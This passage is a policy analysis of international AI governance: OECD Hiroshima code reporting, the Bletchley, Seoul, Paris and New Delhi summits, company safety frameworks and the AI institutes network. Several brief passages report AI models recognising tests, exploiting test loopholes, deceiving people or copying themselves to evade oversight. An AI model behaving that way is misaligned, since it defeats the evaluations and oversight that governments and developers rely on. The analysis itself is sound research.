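The number of reporting organisations rose from 25 to 31, with a lot of turnover. According to the OECD's list, sixteen of the first-round organisations reported again in October 2026 and nine did not, including SoftBank and Preferred Networks of Japan and AI21 of Israel. Nine of the fifteen newcomers were French. France held the presidency and the launch took place in Paris, so French recruiting may explain much of the growth. If so, the number could fall again under a presidency less interested in the subject.

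The number of pledges is a poor guide to the number of reports. OECD (2026) announced in May that more than 50 organisations had promised to use version 2.0 of the framework, but only about 20 of them had published a report by 19 November.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported in both rounds, and Google appears to have done so too. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined in October 2026. Three leading developers, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI (which makes the Grok models), have never reported. Meta and Mistral helped to shape the questionnaire, and Mistral was among those that pledged a report in May. Amazon published a first-round report in October 2025, more than six months after the first deadline. It pledged another, but had published nothing under version 2.0 by 19 November.

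The OECD does not penalise these companies for not taking part, and they gain little from reporting while few people know that the reports exist. Bogen and colleagues noted that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework had filled it in. They proposed that governments and large buyers of AI should count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts or funding. A G7 government could do this without a new international text, but it would be rewarding companies for unverified answers.

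### What the reports show

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), summarises by theme the answers in the 20 reports available at the time. The OECD set out the main findings in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Large technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents on their models' abilities and limits, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed such information mainly in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only the larger ones were trying out watermarks and similar marks of origin. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier summary of the first 19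 reports, also found that openness about training data was inconsistent.

The findings about weak spots are probably the most reliable, since a company gains little by reporting that it has no watermarking. The favourable findings need more caution. When the OECD (2025) announced the paper, it said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the evidence for this is the developers' own reports. The OECD also concluded that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception". Reports from 20 volunteers are weak evidence for that, because organisations with something to be proud of are more likely to come forward and there was no earlier round of reports to show a trend.

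Two groups of researchers have gathered evidence beyond the reports. In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues, who work at three Japanese universities, interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven of them Japanese and four American. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on each company, usually speaking to the person who had drafted its report, and promised anonymity. They then discussed their results with companies, officials and academics in Tokyo on 3 June.

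Some drafters had written to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms, and others had written for regulators, business customers or the general public. Many had not known how much detail to give, or whether to describe one model or the whole company. Even when they had written for outsiders, many said that preparing the answers made departments work together and helped them agree on who was accountable. These accounts are the best evidence that the framework changes anything, but they come from people who had already chosen to take part and had reason to think the effort worthwhile. The other eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not give interviews.

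Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, studied 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and collected 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the AI field as a whole. Even in this interested group, about half knew of the framework only in general terms. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business, although the report is not flattering to the companies.

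The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and only one was mainly about specific models. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees. Most reports did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned or was trying out. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions. An organisation asked whether it has a privacy policy will naturally say yes and then describe it in general terms.

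A self-report is a dated public statement by a company about its own practice, which journalists and regulators can later hold it to. It does not prove that the company did what it described, or that the practice reduced any risk. The reports also cannot show whether the Hiroshima code made a difference. OpenAI already had its red-teaming network and Anthropic its Transparency Hub, and both companies largely told the OECD about work they had begun for other reasons.

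### Open questions, tick boxes and audits

Version 1 consisted mostly of open questions, which suit very different organisations but produce answers that are hard to compare. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes some of the wide variation between reports to the form's lack of structure. Participants asked the OECD for set answers to choose from. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, most questions start with boxes to tick, followed by an open answer. The number of main questions fell from 39 to 31, but many now have several parts, so the form may not be much shorter for a company to which every question applies.

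Tick boxes make it easy to count how many organisations use a method, but they show little about how well they use it. A company that hires one contractor for two days and a company that works with 100 testers for months can both tick "independent third-party red teaming". The OECD has added a space for "tools used / metrics used" after most questions, apparently in response to the complaint about missing numbers. But it asks only which tools and metrics an organisation uses, so an organisation can name a test without giving its score.

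The choice of boxes can also favour one side of a dispute. In the list of copyright safeguards, an organisation can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of data, or that it prepares data through a "transformative" process. Both terms come from the argument, often made in American copyright cases, that training on protected works is lawful, so they describe developers' legal position more than a safeguard for copyright holders.

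The other difficulty is the range of organisations. The OECD now asks each one whether it develops models, develops applications or deploys AI, and marks which questions suit each role. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a separate, lighter form for organisations with little capacity, so that the main one could stay demanding, but the OECD kept a single form. Only one of its 31 main questions, on sources of training data, is for model developers alone. The new version goes further than the old one on frontier risks. The OECD now asks how an organisation decides that a severe risk is "unreasonable", which the code gives no way to measure. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its decision-making process instead. There are also new questions about AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence.

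*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. Version 2.0 comes close to this in places. For instance, it invites examples of situations in which a system could pose an intolerable risk, but these are optional, and companies do not have to match risks with measures. A long list of security controls can therefore look impressive without covering the most important danger. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and other developers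 whose shares were not publicly traded. Still, the result suggests that companies free to choose which risks they report will not necessarily choose the ones that experts consider most serious.

An independent audit would address the problem of trust more directly, because the auditor could look at test records, interview staff and compare the report with what the company did. The arguments against requiring one are that it would demand far more than a few hours' work from a small firm, and that large companies might stop reporting. Ema and colleagues think audits belong in a separate mechanism. When they showed companies a trial ranking of the reports in Tokyo, some objected strongly. The OECD has recorded the same objection, that a ranking could punish companies for being honest about their weaknesses. The objection has some merit while reports are voluntary and differ so much in scope.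 But companies also have an interest in avoiding comparisons in which they might do badly, and customers would find a comparison useful.

Bogen and colleagues propose a cheaper step, in which a company would state which parts of its report an outsider had audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. Nobody would have to commission an audit, but readers could tell which answers had been checked. Version 2.0 has no such question about the report itself, and adding one would be the simplest improvement the OECD could make.

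Climate reporting shows how a voluntary scheme can lead to formal rules. Saeri and colleagues recount that companies first disclosed their emissions inconsistently, that a common framework followed in 2017, and that standard-setters later built it into international rules. They cite a study finding that British listed companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers after the government made them report. That cut followed a legal duty, and emissions are easier to measure than the quality of a company's AI testing, so the study is weak evidence of what voluntary AI reports can achieve. It does support using those reports to work out what a later duty should require.

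### Whether one report can also satisfy the law

Some laws already impose overlapping duties. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state.

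To make the overlap useful, the OECD lets organisations name the EU code of practice in version 2.0 as a source of their risk categories and as one of the standards they apply. Hersey reported that companies in the first round had already emphasised EU legislation as a basis for their approach to governing AI.

Even so, a company cannot meet its EU duties just by submitting its OECD report. The OECD states that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". The documents also differ in ways that better drafting would not remove. The OECD publishes everything it receives and therefore forbids confidential material, but a regulator may need details that a company would not publish, such as how an attacker could get past a safeguard. The EU duties concern particular models, while most OECD reports describe the company as a whole. A yearly report also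 cannot replace telling an authority promptly about a serious incident.

A company can use the same preparation for its regulatory documents and its OECD report. It makes sense to write the detailed documents for the regulator first and draw the public OECD report from them, because a general report does not contain enough detail to work in the other direction. California's published frameworks are easier to reuse because they are already public, but a developer that merely links to one repeats the problem with Anthropic's answers. Companies also need to keep the versions consistent. Officials who hold the confidential file can also read the OECD report, and they may question a claim that appears only in the public version.

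Duplication is hardly a problem for many participants. RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and a Korean school do not have to file the model reports that the EU expects of OpenAI. Large companies outside the AI industry often publish very little about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge no AI risk. Even an unverified OECD report gives such a company's customers more information than they would otherwise have.

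## Dividing the work with the Bletchley and Seoul summits

The first AI summit opened two days after the G7 published the Hiroshima code. At Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, governments took on testing models themselves and commissioning a joint assessment of the science, neither of which the G7 had attempted. They also collected promises from AI developers that covered many of the same topics as the code.

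### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, including ministers, industry leaders, academics and representatives of civil society groups. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as participants. Twenty-one of the countries were outside the G7, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

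The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because people fail to control them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said they would build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and develop policies at home, which might differ from country to country. They did not set a deadline for developers or a threshold at which they should stop.

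Christodorescu and colleagues note that nearly all the declaration's wider concerns, such as fairness and privacy, had appeared in earlier texts, including the OECD principles. The attention to frontier models was newer, and so was China's signature on a text about them, since China had not helped write the Hiroshima code. The declaration required little of its signatories, which probably made it easier for China and the United States to accept the same wording.

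The testing plan came from a smaller meeting on the second day. Leaders of the G7 states, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore met companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders test the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests would cover risks to national security, public safety and society. Governments would share the results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution.

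The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They had no legal duty to do so, and access came slowly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given the British institute access. The plan later had some effect, since OpenAI told the OECD in 2025 that the American and British institutes had tested its models.

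Some participants wanted to go further. The chair's summary lists ideas for later summits, including a legal basis for the voluntary commitments, a rule that developers must prove a model safe before releasing it, and government testing early in a model's training.

### The scientific report

The countries at Bletchley also welcomed a British plan for a report on the state of the science. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. The second came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

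More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of an advisory panel that comments on the drafts. The published list of nominating bodies includes China, the EU, the OECD, the UN and every G7 state except the United States. The panel gives only technical advice, and the writers have full control over the content, so no government can veto a finding. In return, the writers make no policy recommendations.

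The G7 has nothing comparable. Its nearest equivalent, the OECD's 2023 stocktaking report, summarised what member governments said about their concerns, whereas Bengio's team assesses published research. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the test. A government institute could therefore get all the access companies promised at Bletchley and still miss a dangerous ability.

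The report is also a rare example of a planned division of work. For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. They did this partly to complement the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which looks at broader concerns. The team also used research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios of future progress.

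### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts that governments adopted.

Eleven parties signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration: the seven G7 states, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Only the last three are outside the G7. The same eleven had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley, so the core group at both summits was the G7 plus three other countries. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they announced a "shared ambition" to create a network for the science of AI safety.

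The next day, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, 20 of them outside the G7, adopted a wider statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley declaration but did not join this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The ministers were more specific about danger than the leaders and named two abilities of AI systems that could pose severe risks: helping people to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

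China joined the ministers' discussions on safety in Seoul, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but signed neither statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, records that China signed again at the next summit, in Paris.

Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made their own promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it assesses severe risks, at what point it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that point. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows the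 last additions on 7 February 2025.

### How the G7 and the summits were connected

The G7 process and the summits involved many of the same people and companies. Digital ministers ran the Hiroshima AI Process for the G7 and also committed their governments to the scientific report at Bletchley. All seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023 also signed the Seoul commitments, as did Mistral AI, which later helped the OECD design its questionnaire.

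The G7 and summit texts also refer to each other, some more directly than others. The G7 leaders ended their statement of 30 October 2023 by looking forward to the British summit. The Bletchley Declaration mentions "common principles and codes of conduct" as one useful approach but doesn't name the G7. In the chair's summary, the UK Government wrote that participants expected the Hiroshima principles and code to "establish a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI".

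At Seoul, the leaders promised to keep supporting efforts to put the Hiroshima code into practice. They did no more than "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made at the same summit, so on paper they backed the G7's code more firmly. They also acknowledged the Friends Group, the states that support the Hiroshima process. The ministers' statement, which had many more signatories from outside the G7, mentions neither the G7 nor the code.

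The code is thus named only where G7 members were in the majority. States that had no say in drafting it may have been unwilling to endorse it, or the hosts may have avoided asking them.

### Whether anyone planned the division

The chair's "baseline" sentence and the Seoul leaders' support for the code are the main evidence that this division of work was planned. On this view, the G7 wrote the general rules for developers, and the summits built on them with testing and science. One of the five objectives the British government published for Bletchley on 4 September 2023 also included finding ways to support "national and international frameworks".

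The dates suggest a less orderly division of work. Another of the five objectives concerned the measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. Three days after the objectives were announced, the G7 digital ministers committed to writing a code on the same subject. On 27 October the British government released its own detailed list of company practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), and seven leading developers published their safety policies at its request. The G7 published the Hiroshima code on 30 October. Britain belongs to the G7 and would have had little reason to issue a separate list that week if the members had agreed to leave company conduct to the Hiroshima process.

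The Seoul commitments support the same conclusion. The companies signed a new text that does not mention the code, although the simplest way to build on a baseline would have been to promise to follow the code and then add to it.

Natorski distinguishes between states adding AI to the agenda of existing groups and creating new groups for AI alone. Governments did both in 2023, through the G7 and the summits, but none of the main texts from either includes a division of work between them. The division seems to have come from two separate initiatives, which officials then connected with a few friendly references. Officials may have agreed more in private, but the British list and the Seoul commitments make a detailed plan unlikely.

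### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments compared

The table sets the code's eleven actions beside the Seoul company commitments, followed by four points that do not correspond to any single action.

| Subject | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing and reducing risk | Seven kinds of risk to look for | Severe risks only, with no list | In both |
| 2. Problems after release | Watch for flaws, incidents and misuse | Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Partly in both |
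| 3. Public reports on abilities and limits | A report for every significant release | A general promise to report | In both |
| 4. Sharing information | Includes reporting incidents | "Work toward" sharing, with more detail for the home government | Partly in both |
| 5. Risk management policies | Adopt and disclose them, including on privacy | Publish a safety framework and assign staff and resources | In both |
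| 6. Security | Model weights, servers, data and premises | Mainly unreleased model weights | In both |
| 7. Marking AI-generated content | All content, where technically feasible | Audio and visual content | In both |
| 8. Research on risks | Societal, safety and security risks | Societal risks | In both |
| 9. AI for global problems | Also covers digital literacy | General promise | In both |
| 10. Technical standards | Help to develop and use them | Contribute to them and take them into account | In both |
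| 11. Data, privacy and copyright | Developers "are encouraged" to protect them | Nothing | Code only |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | None | Each company sets and explains its own | Seoul only |
| Outside checks on the company's promises | No requirement to explain them | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Seoul only |
| Deadline | None | A framework by the Paris summit | Seoul only |
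| When to hold a system back | If it poses "substantial risks" | If the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Possible conflict |

Ten of the eleven actions in the G7 code have at least a partial counterpart in the Seoul text. Most of this overlap comes from the eight White House commitments of July 2023, which the G7 expanded into its code. In the Seoul text, before the numbered commitments, companies promise to follow eight current "best practices", from red-teaming to developing AI for the world's greatest challenges, and these match the White House list one for one. Several companies were therefore promising for the third time in ten months to protect their model weights and to help users recognise AI-generated content.

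The numbered commitments contain most of what was new. Under the Seoul text, unlike the code, a company has to choose risk thresholds, explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. If it cannot bring the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. The wording is also firmer, because named companies state what they "will" do, while the G7 could only tell developers in general what they "should" do.

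A careful developer can follow both the G7 code and the Seoul commitments, since neither forbids what the other requires. They could still conflict over when to hold back a model. Suppose a company sets its threshold at help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. A model that helps only with smaller attacks would fall below that threshold, so the company could release it and keep its Seoul promise. But the same model might pose "substantial risks" under the code, and the company should then hold it back. Since the G7 never defined "substantial", the company would probably follow its own threshold.

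Disclosure could cause a smaller conflict. Under the code, a transparency report should include red-teaming results. The Seoul companies may keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home government. The Seoul rule is more sensible for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but a company could also use the commercial exception to hide an embarrassing result.

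### Which companies published a safety framework

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments had published a safety policy by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
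| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that broke the promise, which matches the total of the last two rows. The eight include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) and Inflection AI, which had made the White House commitments and publicly welcomed the Hiroshima code.

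Many companies were slow to publish their frameworks. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to a November update to Bengio's first report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February, shortly after the deadline, that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Meta and xAI are now on METR's list of companies with a framework.

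In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI scored the quality of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, assessing and reducing risk. The best company received only about a third of the available marks. The low scores mean that most of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to know what the company would do in a crisis. SaferAI's standard was demanding, so a company could score low without breaking its Seoul promise.

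The Seoul text also allows companies to rewrite their frameworks, as long as they explain the changes publicly. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 later that year. Frequent revisions may reflect new evidence about models, or they may loosen a promise that had become inconvenient. Readers can't tell which from a count of published frameworks, so they have to compare the versions.

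The summit deserves only part of the credit for the twelve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the commitments as inspired by them. For the other nine, the public promise and the deadline probably made a difference, although none of the trackers can show what those companies would have done otherwise.

The record on the earlier White House promises suggests that the type of company matters a good deal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept those promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have also published a Seoul framework. They have large safety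 teams, and the Forum issues guidance on how to write a framework.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research that found companies performed best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts all cover weight security, so repeated commitments do not seem to have helped much. However, companies may do more on security than they are willing to disclose.

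Some participants at Bletchley wanted voluntary frameworks to become law, and this has begun to happen, for example in California. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that a few jurisdictions had started to make such practices compulsory, though most were still voluntary.

### The network of institutes

The network the Seoul leaders had in mind began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four are outside the G7. Germany and Italy are not members themselves, though the Commission is. The institutes planned to cooperate on research, on testing methods, on interpreting test results, and on including countries with less technical capacity. The statement describes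 their work as building on the Seoul Statement of Intent and does not mention the Hiroshima code.

A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also presents public trust as necessary for AI adoption. The G7 leaders had made a similar shift in language at Kananaskis six months earlier, and the American government took part in both decisions, so the official explanation is plausible but probably incomplete.

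Both the network's work and its name have become more technical. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, summarised the San Diego discussions in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that testers should decide an evaluation's purpose before starting, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They also wanted tests in more languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

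They did not settle whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. This is a basic question for a group that governments founded to study safety. Without a risk model, a tester can report that one AI model scores higher than another on a set of biology questions, but cannot easily tell a minister whether the difference is dangerous.

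The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains to independent organisations that test AI models how to choose suitable tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes published separate papers on some open questions in AI measurement. Canada's covers details that testers should withhold, such as data on chemical or biological weapons, so the network still works on dangerous capabilities. The network's next guidance will pay particular attention to AI agents.

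This first guidance came twenty months after the launch in San Francisco. The G7 finished the Hiroshima code in only five months, but the code's negotiators did not have to agree on how to measure anything.

### Useful division or duplication

If the G7 and the summits divide the work well, they should produce different things, reach different countries and companies, and use each other's results. Signs of duplication would be companies answering similar questions twice, and promises that nobody follows up on because each group expects the other to do it.

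The G7 and the summits do divide the work on science and testing. The G7 has no institute or independent panel of scientists, and it would struggle to run either because its presidency changes every year. The summits also brought in countries outside the G7. Twenty of them signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, and experts nominated by China still advise on Bengio's report.

The company commitments made at Seoul reached some developers that the G7's reporting process had not. G42, an Emirati firm that was not eligible to report to the OECD as of January 2026, has published a Seoul framework, and so have Meta and xAI, which have never reported. Without these commitments, there would be less public information about how the three companies plan to handle severe risks.

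The most active developers plainly duplicate some work. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a Seoul framework and reported to the OECD, and the first deadlines for the two were only about two months apart. Mistral AI signed at Seoul but has delivered neither a framework nor an OECD report. Each scheme has its own list of participants, so a reader would notice this only by comparing the two.

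The arrangement is weakest on follow-up. The OECD collects reports on the Hiroshima code, but the Seoul text names no body to check whether companies publish their frameworks or follow them. METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project took on parts of this checking, but none of them can demand documents from a company.

The two sets of promises have started to converge. The questions on severe risk in version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire resemble the Seoul text, so a company with a good safety framework can use it to answer them. The OECD could reduce the duplication further by recording whether each organisation has published a Seoul framework and when the framework last changed. This would also give the commitments their first official record.

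The network of institutes could also help through the talks on comparing risk assessments that the G7 digital ministers proposed in May 2026. If those talks succeed, the institutes could supply the assessment methods, and the OECD could ask companies to report results produced with them.

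## Keeping the work connected after Seoul: Paris, New Delhi and the Paris Call

At Seoul in May 2024, ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe AI risk ready for the next summit, but the Paris statement of February 2025 contains none. France had given the meeting a different purpose, and a year later India moved the focus of the series further towards the spread of AI. Frontier safety came back in November 2026, in a declaration that France arranged outside both the summit series and the G7, although it was chairing the G7 at the time.

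### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The signatories of the final statement set six priorities: wider access to AI, open and trustworthy AI, innovation without too much market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and better coordination of international governance (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

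In line with these priorities, a group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to provide shared data, models, computing power and technical help to projects that serve the public. Participants also discussed AI's energy use, a first for one of the summits, partly to encourage investment in sustainable hardware and infrastructure. They planned a network of observatories to study how AI affects employment.

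The signatories gave safety one short paragraph. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on transparency and AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention weapons or the loss of human control, which had been central at both earlier summits.

The link with the G7 reached more countries in Paris but involved weaker commitments. Fifty-three states outside the G7, including China and India, signed a statement that acknowledges the Hiroshima AI Process. The process appears in a long list with UN resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the G20. The Seoul leaders had promised to support efforts to put the Hiroshima code into practice, but the Paris signatories made no such promise. They reaffirmed a commitment to align governance efforts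 and avoid duplication, but did not make anyone responsible for doing so. The OECD's reporting framework for the code, which opened three days before the summit, was a more useful connection than anything in the statement.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign

In a speech at the summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and said he wanted policies for growth to come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Computer Weekly reported that he also criticised cooperation with China, as well as foreign governments that were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. President Macron argued at the same summit that AI needed rules to move forward.

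Vance's speech explains the administration's attitude better than its refusal to sign, because the Paris statement would not have imposed a rule on any company. But the signatories did back a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. That may have been the harder part for Washington to accept, given how firmly it has since rejected global governance of AI.

Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions of national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The government also said it would sign only what was in the national interest, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The French presidency left open the possibility of more countries signing in the hours after the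 event, but neither country is on the list Canada published.

French negotiators could not easily have met both objections, because adding the detail on governance that the British wanted would have made the text less acceptable to the Americans.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account by participants, reports that India opened the summit to 300,000 people, compared with about 150 who attended Bletchley. The participants found it more of a trade show than a policy conference. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

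The summit's declaration came out late on the Saturday, a day later than expected. Fortune counted 88 countries and international organisations that had endorsed it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes all seven G7 states and China, as well as Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

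India organised the declaration around seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. Under each theme, the signatories welcomed, in very cautious terms, something that working groups had prepared for the summit. These products include a charter on access to basic AI resources and the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt.

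The declaration requires very little of governments, and it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would clearly break it. Governments "take note" of seven of these products and "recognize" others. The passage on secure AI endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, while "safety" and "risk" do not appear.

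This probably explains why the United States could sign. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He also spent much of his speech offering American chips and models to countries that wanted more control over their own AI. Brookings suggests that the signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies. The signature is only modest evidence of this, since signing required nothing of the United States.

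### The Hiroshima process at New Delhi

The New Delhi Declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives" and does not name the G7, the Hiroshima process or any earlier summit. The work stayed connected through meetings held around the summit, most of which involved Japan or the OECD.

On 17 February the OECD, Japan's communications ministry, Microsoft and the Indian technology company Infosys held a session on the Hiroshima reporting framework. They discussed how countries with different policies could still expect the same kinds of disclosure from AI developers. Brookings reports that the panel also discussed the second version of the questionnaire, which the OECD launched three months later. GPAI ministers, who met alongside the summit, made wider participation in the framework one of their priorities.

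Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the leaders' session in a video message that Japan would expand the Hiroshima process's Friends Group to more countries, including in the Global South, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). She also announced that the group's ministers would meet in Tokyo in March, Adnkronos reported in *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). Japan had co-chaired the working group that wrote New Delhi's guidance note on AI governance. In a later joint statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, India and Japan discussed the note's principles alongside those of the Hiroshima process.

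At the summit, several companies voluntarily pledged to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI, with the next summit as the deadline, and to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and cultures. In *The Big Picture*, The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. If they do, outsiders will have an official place to look for results, which the Seoul commitments still lack.

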